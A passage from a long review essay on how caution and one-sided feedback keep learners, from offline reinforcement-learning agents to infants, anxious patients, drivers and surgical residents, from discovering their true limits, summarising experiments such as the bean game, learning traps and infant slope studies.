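They also tested agents on mazes that were not in the recorded data. With records from 200 mazes, the adaptive agent solved 31 per cent of the new ones, compared with 23 per cent for a pessimistic agent. With records from 1,000, the two agents solved 79 and 75 per cent, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The adaptive agent's gains were also small on standard simulated robot tasks. The researchers think the datasets for those tasks leave few competing hypotheses for an agent to choose between.

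*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) has an example closer to options A and B. An agent chooses between two slot machines 100 times. In its recorded data, the first machine pays out half the time and the second never appears. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always plays the first machine, whatever the second would pay. Without a penalty, it tries the second for a while and then settles on the better one. It loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains much more if it is better. Compared with playing only the first machine, ten tries of a second machine that never pays would lose 5 points on average, while 100 plays of one that always pays would gain 50.

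In harder tasks, removing the penalty brings back the overestimates. Ni and colleagues control them by having the agent simulate hundreds of steps ahead with a learned model of the world, so that each estimate depends less on the network's prediction of later rewards. If every step reduces the weight of later rewards by 1 per cent, that prediction keeps 95 per cent of its weight after five simulated steps and less than 1 per cent after 500. The agent stops simulating when its model becomes too uncertain.

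The method's performance depended on the records. It was among the best on 5 of 11 tasks with datasets of poor behaviour, and on 5 of 7 with datasets of middling behaviour and a fair variety of actions. When the behaviour was middling but the actions varied little, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. Adding a small penalty left the average score over 12 simulated walking and running tasks almost unchanged, at about 80 points, while the two largest penalties lowered it to 73 and 57. On one hopping dataset, however, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. As is common in this field, the researchers tuned some of the method's settings by testing policies in the real task, which a warehouse with only records could not do.

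In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) draw on such results to argue more generally that an action missing from the data is uncertain rather than bad, and that an agent that will go on learning needs to keep some probability of trying it. They accept that moderate pessimism may still be necessary, and that strong pessimism suits high-stakes uses. They note that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether an offline policy can improve by acting, and propose scoring agents over several attempts in a row.

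In all these tests of adaptive agents, a bad choice lost the agent some points or at worst spoiled one run, and then the agent started again. Trying one option after another works well when the agent can recover from a wrong choice, but not when a single wrong choice can do irreversible harm.

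## Laboratory experiments on people who avoid risks

To study one-sided feedback in people, psychologists use games that show players an outcome only when they take the risk. In a second version, players also see what they would have got from the options they declined. Comparing the two versions shows how avoidance affects people's beliefs.

### The bean game

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, had 88 students play a computer game in which the only food was beans. Some beans added 10 units of energy and others took 10 away, and each turn used up 1 unit whatever the player did. Players started with 100 units, the maximum, and earned 5 cents for each unit they had at the end. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles, but no simple rule, such as "eat the round ones", separated the good from the bad. Players saw each of 36 beans three times and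 could learn a bean's value only by eating it.

Afterwards, the players sorted beans into good and bad without feedback. They classified 77 per cent of the bad beans correctly but only 61 per cent of the good ones, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also tended to label unfamiliar beans bad, even when those beans were as similar to known good beans as to known bad ones.

Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment with 208 students to test whether players knew the bad beans better because people pay more attention to losses than to gains. They showed about half of the students what each rejected bean would have done. If attention to losses were the reason, these students should also have known the bad beans better, but they did equally well on good and bad beans. The other students, who saw results only for the beans they accepted, again did much worse on the good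 ones.

However, players with full feedback made about as many mistakes overall as players with one-sided feedback. The players with one-sided feedback more often mistook good beans for bad ones.

Two further experiments changed how boldly people played. In one, 130 students solved picture mazes before and during the game. Those who led animals to food, in a game about gaining points, accepted 69 per cent of beans. Those who helped animals escape from predators, in a game about not losing points, accepted 56 per cent. In the other, the researchers varied the payoffs for 137 students. When a good bean added 10 points and a bad one took away 2, a bean was worth trying if it had more than a 1 in 6 chance of being good, and players accepted 73 per cent. When a good bean added 2 points and a bad one took away 10, that chance had to exceed 5 in 6, and players accepted 63 per cent. In both experiments,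 the more cautious group had a larger gap between its knowledge of bad and good beans, but the groups again did not differ detectably in overall accuracy.

In the last experiment, 75 students read notes, supposedly from successful earlier players, about round beans with few speckles. Some notes recommended these beans and others warned against them, and either kind could be false. As with the warehouse robot, experience corrected overestimates but not underestimates. Players with a false recommendation soon ate the beans and learned that they were bad. By the fourth such bean, they avoided them as often as players with a correct warning did. Players with a false warning mostly avoided the beans throughout their 15 chances to try one, and did far worse on them in the final test than any other group.

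The sorting test required players to call every bean good or bad, and it defined a good bean as one they would eat. A player who gave a bean a 40 per cent chance of being good would call it bad, and so would a player who was certain it was bad. Some of the apparent false beliefs about good beans may therefore have been only uncertainty.

### The learning trap

People usually look for a rule instead of memorising every case, and this can make one-sided feedback more harmful. Suppose a beekeeper meets bees with two or six legs and with striped or spotted bodies. Only the six-legged striped bees sting. Taking honey from friendly bees earns 1 point, and a sting costs 3:

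| Kind of bee | Result of approaching | Correct rule | "Avoid six legs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two legs, spotted | +1 | approach | approach |
| Two legs, striped | +1 | approach | approach |
| Six legs, striped | −3 | avoid | avoid |
| Six legs, spotted | +1 | approach | avoid |

If the beekeeper tries one bee of each of the first three kinds, the results fit both rules. Only a six-legged spotted bee can show which rule is right, but a beekeeper who adopts the simpler rule avoids those bees. That beekeeper earns 2 points from every four bees instead of 3, and never gets any sign that something is wrong. In this learning trap, the beekeeper generalises from a few stings to all six-legged bees, and so never discovers that stripes matter too.

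A beekeeper who considers only the next bee should try a six-legged spotted one only if its chance of being friendly is above 75 per cent. But if 25 more of that kind are coming, a successful test gains 25 points in all and a failed one still loses 3, so a chance of 11 per cent is enough. People therefore fall into the trap when they give the new bee a modest chance of being friendly but ignore how finding out would help them later.

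Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, used these payoffs in a game with four features, two of them irrelevant. Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021), in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*, report that fewer than a quarter of that game's players with one-sided feedback learned the two-feature rule, and most of the others settled on one feature. When players also saw the outcomes for bees they avoided, most learned the correct rule. FORRT's replication database entry, *The limits of learning*, lists two successful replications by other researchers. In one, the two feedback groups differed by 0.46 standard deviations in how closely they followed a one-feature rule, compared with 0.60 in the original.

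In 2015 Rich and Gureckis ran an earlier version of the experiment, in which 101 people played 64 rounds, earning 2 cents for honey and losing 10 for a sting. In a final test without feedback, players who had seen every outcome chose correctly 81.5 per cent of the time, and those with one-sided feedback 71.5 per cent. The first group thought that 28 per cent of hives held dangerous bees and the second thought 36 per cent, when the true figure was 25. About 40 per cent of the first group and 23 per cent of the second could name the two features that mattered. The evidence that the groups differed in their estimates or in naming the features was only marginal. Most of the fully informed players couldn't name the features either, so avoidance was only part of the problem. The two groups' average scores in the test did not differ significantly.

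In this experiment, players with one-sided feedback explored at first but stopped too soon. In the first 16 rounds, they approached more bees than players who saw every outcome anyway, which suggests that they valued the information.

Rich and Gureckis also simulated the game with a standard model of how people learn categories. The model fell into the trap when it got feedback only on the bees it approached. It escaped when it got feedback on the same number of bees chosen at random, so the cause was which bees it got feedback on rather than how few. It also escaped when the researchers stopped it from learning to ignore features, but it then took longer to learn which bees to avoid.

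Li and colleagues found that the trap depends on which mistake the simple rule produces. They tested 215 adults, some of them in a reversed game where only one kind of bee in four was friendly. Approaching a friendly bee earned 3 points, and approaching any other bee lost 1 point. With one-sided feedback, the odds that a player used the two-feature rule rather than a one-feature rule were about eight times as high in the reversed game as in the original. Li and colleagues suggest that frequent losses make people pay closer attention. A simpler explanation may be that the one-feature rule in the reversed game, "approach six legs", leads players to approach some dangerous bees, and they learn from the stings that the rule is wrong. In the original game, the one-feature rule makes players too cautious, so they get no such correction.

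Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025), in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, let trapped players watch a partner who used the best rule. Some escaped, but most did not, largely because they had trouble working out the rule from the partner's choices. A mentor's demonstrations may likewise be of little use if the learner can't tell what they have in common.

### Children and adults

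Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, turned the task into a game for small children. Players started with four stars or stickers and 16 wooden blocks, which had black or white spots or stripes. They could place each block on a machine or put it away. Three of the four kinds of block made the machine show a happy face and earned the player one star or sticker. The fourth kind made it show a sad face, and the player lost two.

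Of 42 adults, 10 per cent learned the correct rule, while 69 per cent followed a one-feature rule. Of 64 children aged four to seven, 70 per cent learned the correct rule, but this excludes 31 children whose answers didn't match what they had seen. A third study, with 64 more children and 45 adults, kept such children in, and the children still learned the rule more often than the adults. The difference was largest for four- and five-year-olds. It was not clear for blocks of a new colour, so the children's advantage may have been limited to the blocks they had handled.

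The third study also measured beliefs separately from caution. For each of the first four blocks, players decided whether to try it, guessed whether it was good, and then saw the result if they had tried it. Children and adults made similar guesses. But when they expected a block to be bad, adults tried it about 6 per cent of the time, six- and seven-year-olds 28 per cent, and four- and five-year-olds 76 per cent. This difference in caution led to differences in what the groups later knew. Among players who had tried the same number of blocks, age made no detectable difference to whether they learned the rule.

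The youngest children lost stickers in gaining their knowledge, finishing with 8.75 on average, compared with 10.53 for the older children and 11.16 stars for the adults. A player who knew the correct rule from the start would have finished with 16, and one who knew only a one-feature rule with 12. The adults' caution was more reasonable than it looks, because each kind of block appeared only four times. Testing a doubtful kind could gain at most 4 stars, even the first time it appeared, and might lose 2, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above one third.

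In the fourth study, Liquin and Gopnik chose which blocks each player tested. Some players saw results for all four kinds of block, as an adventurous child would. Others saw results for only three, as a typical adult would. With all four, 59 per cent of 4- and 5-year-olds and 43 per cent of adults gave the correct rule. With three, 16 per cent of the children and 6 per cent of the adults did. Showing all four kinds comes close to showing players the outcomes of blocks they would have avoided, and it helped both age groups a lot. Still, more than half of the adults missed the rule even with all the evidence.

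The children's boldness doesn't look like a careful strategy for gaining information. Even after the researchers had told them the rule and demonstrated it, the children tried 57 per cent of the bad blocks, while the adults tried 7 per cent. *The benefits of immature cognitive control* (Blanco, Turner and Sloutsky, 2023) offers a different explanation, that children spread their attention more widely and so notice features that adults ignore. The swapped evidence shows that experience matters a great deal, but it doesn't rule out a role for attention.

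### Bad luck or small samples

In the games described so far, each item always gave the same result. Denrell and March's hot stove effect concerns options whose payoffs vary, where a run of bad luck makes a learner give up on an option. Rich and Gureckis say that researchers have found this effect surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

A rival explanation is that people rely on a few remembered results and so give too little weight to rare events. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, compared the two ideas with 42 students in Kyoto. In each of three problems, students chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons and saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. In every problem, one button paid slightly more on average. The table shows how often people chose it in earlier work by Barron and Erev and in Fujikawa's experiment. The last column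 gives the rate for a person who, on every turn, compares three remembered results at random from each button and picks the better set:

| Better button | Other button | Barron and Erev | Fujikawa | Three remembered results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points, 80% of the time | 3 points always | 63% | 48% | 51% |
| 4 points, 20% of the time | 3 points, 25% of the time | 51% | 55% | 53% |
| 32 points, 10% of the time | 3 points always | 28% | 22% | 27% |

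The first problem matters most because the two explanations predict opposite choices there. Zeros are rare in that problem, so a person who relies on small samples will often overlook them and choose the better button. The hot stove effect makes people avoid that button after a zero. Fujikawa concluded from the 48 per cent that the two effects were about equally strong. But the figures in the last column assume no hot stove effect and still match his averages fairly well, so the averages don't show whether he was right.

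In the third problem, 20 of the 42 students chose the better button less than 5 per cent of the time, and four of them pressed it once or never. If the students had compared three remembered results on each turn, nearly all of them would have chosen it about 27 per cent of the time. Eight students almost never chose the better button in the first problem, but in the second, where neither button was safe, nobody chose it less than a third of the time. It looks as if some people gave up on the better button after early disappointments, as the hot stove effect predicts. But a simple preference for a certain payoff could produce the same pattern, and two students in the first problem never tried the better button.

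Showing players what the other button would have paid could separate these explanations. People who had given up on the better button after bad luck should return to it, while people who like certainty should not. Fujikawa notes that some of the clearest evidence for neglect of rare events comes from experiments with such feedback, so people seem to rely on small samples even when the hot stove effect can't occur. That habit can also make them too bold, because someone who remembers only a few safe results will tend to overlook a rare disaster.

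### Fear and avoidance

Avoidance can preserve fear in the same way. Suppose a light has often come just before an electric shock, and a person can prevent the shock by pressing a button. If the experimenter secretly disconnects the shock, a person who presses the button every time sees the light and feels nothing. They would also feel nothing if the shock were still connected, so they get no evidence that the danger has gone. The bean players with a false warning were in a similar position. Therapists often ask anxious patients to face what they fear because avoiding it can deny them this evidence.

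Caution can change with experience, however. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2024) models a learner with two systems. One learns the overall value of each action from rewards and punishments. The other, a fear system, learns only how much punishment to expect in each situation, and pushes the learner to withdraw. A weight ω between 0 and 1 sets the fear system's influence. In the flexible version of the model, ω rises when recent outcomes have been surprising and falls as they become predictable.

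Mahajan and colleagues tested this learner in a simulated maze with painful squares and a rewarding goal. Fixing ω at 0.5 reduced the pain but slowed the learner. At 0.9, the learner had trouble reaching the goal and did badly on both speed and pain. The learner that could adjust ω was almost as safe as the one fixed at 0.5 and much faster. Its ω settled at 0.42 instead of zero because one move in ten still didn't go in the intended direction.

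Another simulation showed how fixed fear can restrict learning. One arm of a T-shaped maze led to a reward of 0.1. The other led to a reward of 1, but only after punishments of at least 0.5. Without the fear system, the learner chose the two arms about equally often, because the delay in reaching the larger reward reduced its value. As ω increased, the learner visited the painful arm less, and its estimates for the squares leading to the larger reward became less accurate. Mahajan and colleagues suggest very high, fixed values of ω as a model of anxiety.

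Twenty-eight people then took part in a virtual reality experiment. They saw four kinds of jellyfish and had to touch each one or pull their hand back, and the wrong choice could bring a painful shock. Two of the kinds initially gave a shock on half of their trials, whatever the participant chose. From halfway through the experiment, the right choice for these kinds avoided the shock 80 per cent of the time. Over 240 trials, participants received an average of 89 shocks, compared with about 120 for random choices.

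A model with flexible fear fitted people's choices and reaction times better than one with fixed fear, which suggests that people may relax their caution as they learn. However, direct tests of the predicted changes in behaviour were not statistically significant. The danger also only became more predictable during the experiment, never less, so the weaker influence of fear later on may partly reflect the passage of time. Participants saw an outcome whether they touched the jellyfish or withdrew, so the experiment doesn't test whether avoidance stops people from unlearning a false fear.

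### From beans to abilities

All these experiments measured beliefs about things that don't depend on the player, such as the value of a bean, rather than beliefs about the player's own limits. None of them asked people to predict their own success at tasks of different difficulty and then tested them on the tasks they had avoided.

The learning trap could carry over directly to learning about one's own ability. A cyclist who falls twice on wet cobblestones might avoid all cobblestones and never find out that dry ones are manageable. But two features of ability should weaken such traps. People can often rank tasks by difficulty, so a cyclist who rides easily over small cobblestones learns something about larger ones. The beans in the bean game had no such order, by design. People also get graded feedback from effort and near misses, whereas the only feedback from a bee is whether it stings.

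Practice is another difference, and it could make the harm worse. A bean stays good however often people avoid it, but a cyclist who avoids cobblestones doesn't get better at riding on them, so an underestimate of ability can become accurate over time. To measure how caution affects self-knowledge, researchers could have people throw balls at targets, with half choosing their distances and half throwing from distances the researchers set. Everyone would then predict their success at every distance and be tested at each one. The researchers would have to compare each person's predictions with their own test results, because the two groups would have practised at different distances and might no longer be equally skilled.

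## Infants, therapy patients and trainees

Psychologists have run experiments much like this on babies. They find the steepest slope or widest gap a baby can manage, then watch what the baby attempts below and above that limit. In *Learning in the Development of Infant Locomotion*, Karen Adolph (1997) followed infants from their first week of crawling until several weeks after they began to walk. She tested them on a walkway that tilted by up to 36 degrees, with an experimenter beside them to catch them if they fell.

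### How babies come to judge slopes and gaps

In their first weeks of crawling, the infants plunged headfirst down slopes that were far too steep for them. Over the following weeks their judgement improved, until they crawled down the slopes they could manage and slid down or avoided the others. When they began to walk, they went over the edge of slopes they had just learned to avoid. A new walker might refuse to crawl down a 36-degree slope and try to walk down it moments later. The infants took as long to learn to judge slopes when walking as they had when crawling.

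In *Learning to Move*, Adolph (2008) argues that each posture is a separate balance problem, with its own muscles, viewpoint and sensations. A sitting baby sways around the hips, a crawling baby around the wrists and a walking baby around the ankles. Similarly, if engineers gave the warehouse robot a new arm, the robot could infer little from its old limit of 70 kg about what the new arm could lift.

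Within one posture, however, experienced infants adjust quickly. When experienced walkers wore shoulder packs filled with lead, the steepest slope they could manage was 4 or 5 degrees shallower, and they refused slopes that they attempted when the packs were light. They had apparently learned to sense how close they were to losing their balance, instead of memorising a maximum slope.

Falling seems to contribute surprisingly little to this learning. Adolph (2000), in *Specificity of Learning*, placed 19 nine-month-olds at the edge of an adjustable gap and encouraged them to reach across it for a toy. They had an average of 104 days' experience of sitting and 45 of crawling. On average, they could span 27 cm when sitting and 10 cm when crawling. At gaps beyond their limit, they fell on 19 per cent of trials when sitting and 61 per cent when crawling. Six babies attempted every gap when crawling,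 including one of 90 cm. When a baby fell on the first attempt at a gap, the experimenter presented it again, and the baby tried again on 88 per cent of these repeats.

The babies could also test their balance without falling, by leaning out over the gap with one arm stretched and then leaning back. This gave them graded feedback at little risk, much as the strain gauge did for the robot. They leaned out equally often when sitting and crawling, but judged the gaps well only when sitting. A new crawler may get the same kind of warning as an experienced sitter but not yet know what it means.

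Everyday practice probably teaches babies their limits if falls at the edge don't. *Change in action* (2009) reports that infants' judgement of slopes improves over weeks of walking, with or without practice on slopes. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls per hour of free play. Beginners wobble even on flat floors, so they get plenty of experience near the limits of their balance without going near a slope.

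Some evidence suggests that judgement does transfer between postures. In 2005 Witherington and colleagues tested 12-month-olds on a visual cliff, where safety glass covers an apparent drop, and found that new walkers avoided the drop, as crawlers did. In Adolph's experiments, by contrast, adults cheered the babies on and offered them toys, which might have made new walkers reckless. Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues tested this explanation in *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific* (2008), with 26 experienced crawlers and 25 new walkers, all 12 months old. Mothers encouraged their babies on some trials and discouraged them on others. The new walkers tried to walk down a 50-degree slope on 75 per cent of trials when encouraged and on more than half when discouraged, so encouragement explains only part of their recklessness.

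Kretch and Adolph (2012), in *Cliff or Step?*, found a similar result at real drop-offs. The 17 new walkers repeatedly stepped over the edge, but the 16 experienced crawlers of the same age refused to crawl over risky drop-offs. The glass may explain some of the disagreement, because a baby can lean on it and then retreat, while the same movement at a real edge would end in a fall.

### Babies who became too cautious

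Some of the experienced crawlers in the 1997 study became so reluctant to fall that they avoided slopes they had crawled down in earlier weeks. This resembles the suspected loop in which caution keeps an agent from learning what it can do, and not knowing keeps it cautious. However, we can't tell from the study whether these babies underestimated their ability or disliked the risk.

Such babies are hard to detect because these experiments count a refusal as a failure. The experimenter makes the slope steeper after each success and shallower after repeated failures or refusals. Adolph and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure underestimates the limits of babies who never fall. Suppose a baby could crawl down 30 degrees but refuses anything above 20. The procedure would put the baby's limit at about 20 degrees, and the baby would seem to judge it perfectly. Researchers identified the overcautious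 crawlers only because these babies had previously managed the slopes they now refused.

*The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) reports that experienced crawlers distinguish safe from risky slopes to within 2 degrees and drop-offs to within 1 cm. These figures are good evidence that experienced crawlers don't overestimate their abilities, but weaker evidence that they don't underestimate them. The gap experiment is better evidence against underestimation, because the sitting babies sometimes attempted gaps beyond their limit and nearly always fell when they tried to reach 12 cm too far.

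### When babies take advice

A mother advising her infant at the edge of a drop-off has much the same role as the mentor in theories of safe learning. In *Decisions at the Brink*, Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016) tested how 30 infants used their mothers' advice. Experienced walkers aged 18 months followed it only at drop-offs right at the limit of their ability, where they had most reason to be unsure. Experienced crawlers aged 12 months also followed it at drop-offs they could manage, so discouragement kept some of them from trying.

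The ten new walkers most needed advice but used it poorly. At drop-offs 6 cm beyond their limit, they tried to walk on 55 per cent of trials when their mothers encouraged them and 64 per cent when their mothers discouraged them. Discouragement helped only at the 90 cm drop-off, where it reduced attempts from 45 to 30 per cent. Karasik and colleagues suggest that new walkers don't realise that they don't know what to do.

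By contrast, experienced walkers in slippery Teflon-soled shoes began to heed advice even on shallow slopes. They could tell that their usual judgement no longer applied. Theories in which an agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations assume that it has this ability, which the new walkers lacked.

### What a fall costs

New walkers fall about 32 times an hour and experienced crawlers about 17 times, according to Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda. But the walkers cover about 300 metres an hour, three times as far as the crawlers, so they fall no more often per metre. They also see more of the room and reach more toys.

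Most of these falls do little harm. In *Walking and falling*, Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024) calculate that a falling infant releases 18 times less energy than it would at adult size and speed. Infants usually resume play within two seconds and don't avoid the place where they fell. About 3 per cent of infants have a fall that needs medical attention.

Infants can learn about balance fairly safely on the floor, but not on a changing table or a staircase. In *Unintentional injuries and potential determinants of falls in young children*, an Italian study of 2,896 children, a quarter had at least one injury in their first year, and falls from raised surfaces caused 77 per cent of the injuries.

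Ossmy and colleagues tested whether low penalties for falling help learning by training a simulated two-legged robot on walking paths recorded from 75 infants. They ran 12,500 simulations, with penalties ranging from zero to 100 times the usual value. Robots trained with no penalty walked farthest and best, and their advantage was larger on paths they hadn't practised. This held even though the test of walking quality subtracted points for falls.

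The researchers suggest that infants stay motivated to practise because falling has few consequences for them. The simulation can't test that part of the explanation, because every robot trained on an hour-long path whatever the penalty. A heavy penalty more likely taught the robots to avoid useful movements. The robots also lost time when they fell, so falling had a drawback even with zero penalty. The study measured how well the robots walked, not whether they could predict when they would fall.

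Infants can learn from a fall if the danger is easy to recognise and recurs in the same place. Joh and Adolph (2006), in *Learning from falling*, had children and adults walk into a distinctively marked foam pit. Children from 15 to 39 months old generally needed several falls before they learned to avoid it, but the share who learned from one fall rose with age. Most everyday falls don't teach infants what to avoid. For example, a baby who trips over its own feet beside a sofa would gain nothing by avoiding sofas.

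### Precautions in exposure therapy

Many anxious patients in exposure therapy take precautions when they face what they fear, such as carrying medication, sitting near an exit or asking for reassurance. Therapists call these precautions safety behaviours. The psychologist Paul Salkovskis argued in 1991 that they can make a false fear persist. A patient who grips a trolley whenever she feels faint in a supermarket may conclude that the trolley stopped her from fainting. Unlike someone who stays at home, she tries and sees the outcome, but she can't tell how much of her success was due to the trolley.

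A precaution should interfere more with learning when the patient gives it more credit for keeping her safe. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she is prone to fainting in supermarkets, and that if she is, she would faint on half of her trips. Ten calm trips without tablets would reduce her estimate of that chance to about 0.1 per cent. If she took tablets that she believed completely prevented fainting, the same ten trips would leave it at 50 per cent. If she believed the tablets only halved the risk, she would still learn from the trips, but more slowly, and her estimate would fall to about 5 per cent.

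Trials have produced mixed results. In 2004 Powers, Smits and Telch found that treatment for a fear of enclosed spaces was less effective when safety aids were available, whether or not people used them. In 2011 Rachman and colleagues let some students with a fear of contamination clean their hands with a wipe after touching each feared object. These students improved about as much as those who had no wipes. The results may differ because the students used the wipes after the contact, so they still learned that they could touch the object and tolerate it.

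A 2016 meta-analysis by Meulders and colleagues found no strong evidence for either removing safety behaviours from exposure or adding them. Some therapists favour allowing a few precautions early in treatment, because a patient who would otherwise refuse to enter the supermarket learns more by going in with tablets than by staying at home. This argument depends on the patient later giving up the tablets, or at least not believing that the visit went well only because of them.

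The evidence from children is more consistent with Salkovskis's theory, but it is limited. The review *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* describes a study in which Hedtke and colleagues examined recordings of therapy with 7- to 13-year-olds. Children who sought more safety during exposure improved less, with a medium effect size. However, the researchers didn't assign children to seek safety or not, so those with more stubborn anxiety may have taken more precautions. The study also didn't follow the children after treatment.

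*Exploring the role of clinical and demographic characteristics* compares people with psychosis who received usual care with others who also received virtual reality therapy, which challenges these habits and lets patients face feared social situations in simulation. Among people who took few precautions at the start, average paranoia scores after treatment were 70 with the therapy and 75 without it, a difference that could have been chance. Among those who took many, the scores were 59 and 85. This fits the idea that precautions had been protecting false beliefs, which the therapy then corrected. But the therapy did more than remove precautions, and people who took many may have differed in other ways that helped them benefit.

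Most of these studies measure fear instead of the accuracy of patients' predictions. *How Do Patients' Fear Prediction and Fear Experience Impact Exposure-Based Therapy* (2025) comes closer to measuring self-knowledge, because it compares the fear that patients with panic disorder expected with the fear they felt. Patients also recorded any precautions they took during each exercise. But the study excluded those who avoided exposure completely, and their expectations may have been the least accurate.

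Many experiments on improving exposure for young people also have a limited range of participants. *A scoping review investigating the use of exposure* covers 22 such studies, 20 of which used university students. Other researchers had replicated few of the findings.

### Drivers who learn to control a skid

Practice near a limit can make people judge their own abilities less accurately. In skid training, for example, drivers practise controlling a sliding car on a closed track. Those who succeed may conclude that they could do the same on an icy road at night.

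Nils Petter Gregersen tested this concern in a 1996 experiment with learner drivers. One group practised braking and swerving in critical situations, with the aim of becoming as skilled as possible. The other group's training was designed to show them that their skill in such situations was limited and unpredictable. Afterwards, the first group rated their skill more highly, but the two groups did equally well when tested, so the difference in confidence came from what the training had led them to believe. The result suggests that experience near a limit isn't enough to teach learners their limits if the lesson is arranged so that they mostly succeed.

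Such overconfidence doesn't necessarily cause crashes. The clearest warning comes from Norway, where a 1988 evaluation by Alf Glad found that crashes rose among young men after training on slippery roads became compulsory. Drivers who feel able to handle ice may drive on it more often or faster, so they may not be safer even if their skills improve.

Ordinary driving does little to correct this. If a driver follows other cars so closely that each trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, the driver still has a 95 per cent chance of making 500 trips in a year without one. Near misses could provide graded feedback, but only if the driver notices them and doesn't treat each one as proof of quick reflexes.

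*Self-Assessed Driving Skills and Risky Driver Behaviour Among Young Drivers* is consistent with this account. Young people with more driving experience were more likely to combine high confidence in their car handling with low regard for safety. Overconfident drivers also reported more traffic violations. But the study surveyed drivers only once and relied on their own reports, so it can't show that experience caused the overconfidence.

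New drivers improve with experience, so some of their growing confidence is justified. Those interviewed for *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* said that steering and changing gear became smoother and needed less attention. But skill and confidence can grow at different rates.

Whether teaching drivers about their limits prevents crashes is less clear. The review *Learning to Drive Safely* describes a study of more than 20,000 young Australians. Those who took a workshop on risk-taking and resilience as well as standard driver education later had fewer crashes than those who took only the standard training. A workshop focused on road risks alone didn't show this benefit. However, participants chose their own programme, and the researchers didn't measure what they had learned. The workshop might have taught them their limits, or only made them more willing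 to refuse a dangerous lift from a friend.

A randomised trial could separate some of these possibilities. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, a trial protocol from December 2025, assigns learner drivers to online training aimed at common causes of crashes, to lessons behind the wheel, or to neither. The researchers expect the online training to reduce crash risk more, and the lessons to improve driving test results more. If they are right, passing the test will be a poor guide to whether a new driver is safe. Their main measure of risk is the number of times drivers brake hard per 100 miles, which gives far more data than waiting for crashes. Asking the drivers to predict their own hard braking would also be useful.

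### Making mistakes on purpose

In error management training, learners explore a task with little guidance and treat mistakes as useful. *Error management for musicians* gives example instructions, such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" These instructions are meant to reduce embarrassment and get learners to think about why an error happened. The usual comparison is error avoidance training, which guides learners step by step so that they make few mistakes.

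Keith and Frese's 2008 meta-analysis combined 24 studies of error management training, which encourages people to make errors as they learn. On average, the training improved performance by 0.44 standard deviations compared with other kinds of training. The benefit was 0.80 standard deviations on tasks that required a new solution, but only 0.20 on tasks similar to those in the training. While the training was under way, trainees did slightly worse than the comparison groups, by 0.15 standard deviations.

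Permission to make mistakes may not help if the tasks are well within the learner's limits. In the randomised trial *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation* (2024), people learned to read CT scans, which are detailed X-ray images of the inside of the body. On new kinds of case, those who had error management training with difficult scans scored 61 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those who had the same kind of training with easy scans and 41 per cent for those trained to avoid errors. The last two scores didn't differ significantly. The warehouse robot would likewise learn little from lifting 10 kg crates, even if it were encouraged to be bold.

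These studies measured how well people performed, but not whether they also became better at predicting their performance. A trainee who scores 61 per cent might have expected 60 or 90. Gregersen's drivers were equally skilled but had different opinions of their skill, so researchers can't assume that better training produces better self-knowledge.

### Surgeons and their supervisors

Hospitals collect trainees' ratings of their own skill. In the United States, qualified doctors called residents train under more senior doctors called attendings, and both can rate the resident's performance in the same operation. *SIMPL data, complex procedures* (2026) compares these ratings for final-year surgical residents performing stomach and weight-loss operations. Attendings rated the residents competent in 36 per cent of evaluations, but the residents rated themselves competent in only 21 per cent.

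If independence improved self-assessment, the two ratings should agree best on operations where residents had the most autonomy. There is no clear sign of this:

| Operation | Autonomous, by attending's rating | Competent, by attending's rating | Competent, by resident's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeve gastrectomy | 60% | 49% | 34% |
| Fundoplication | 55% | 47% | 19% |
| Hiatal hernia repair | 36% | 30% | 16% |
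| Gastric bypass | 35% | 27% | 11% |
| Heller myotomy | 26% | 17% | 0% |

Residents had a good deal of autonomy in both of the first two operations, but the competence ratings differed by 15 points in one and 28 in the other. Five operations are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they also differ in difficulty and in how often residents perform them.

Experience doesn't necessarily bring the ratings closer either. *Surgical resident experience with common bile duct exploration* compares residents with and without a previous evaluation for this operation. Among those without one, 11 per cent of self-ratings and 19 per cent of attendings' ratings put the resident at or above the level needed for independent practice. Among those with at least one, the figures were 27 and 58 per cent, so the gap was 31 percentage points rather than 8.

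Emergency doctors showed the opposite pattern in *Emergency Medicine Residents Consistently Rate Themselves Higher than Attending Assessments*. On most skills, the 18 residents rated themselves about a point higher than attendings rated them. The differences were no longer statistically significant by the fourth year of training, but with so few residents in each year, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

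An attending's rating can differ from a resident's real chance of success. A resident who has always operated with an expert in the room has a similar problem to the patient with tablets. Even after an operation goes well, the resident can't be sure how it would have gone without the expert. Residents may therefore rate themselves low because of a reasonable doubt that the attending, who saw good work, doesn't share. To find out who was right, researchers would have to compare both ratings with the results of the resident's later unsupervised operations.

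### Protection that leaves room for mistakes

How much a protected learner can discover depends partly on when the protection takes effect. In the infant studies, experimenters caught babies only after they had begun to fall, so the babies still felt themselves lose balance. A parent who carries a baby past every staircase prevents the same injuries but also that experience. Likewise, an attending who takes over as soon as a resident hesitates protects the patient, but neither doctor finds out whether the resident would have made a mistake.

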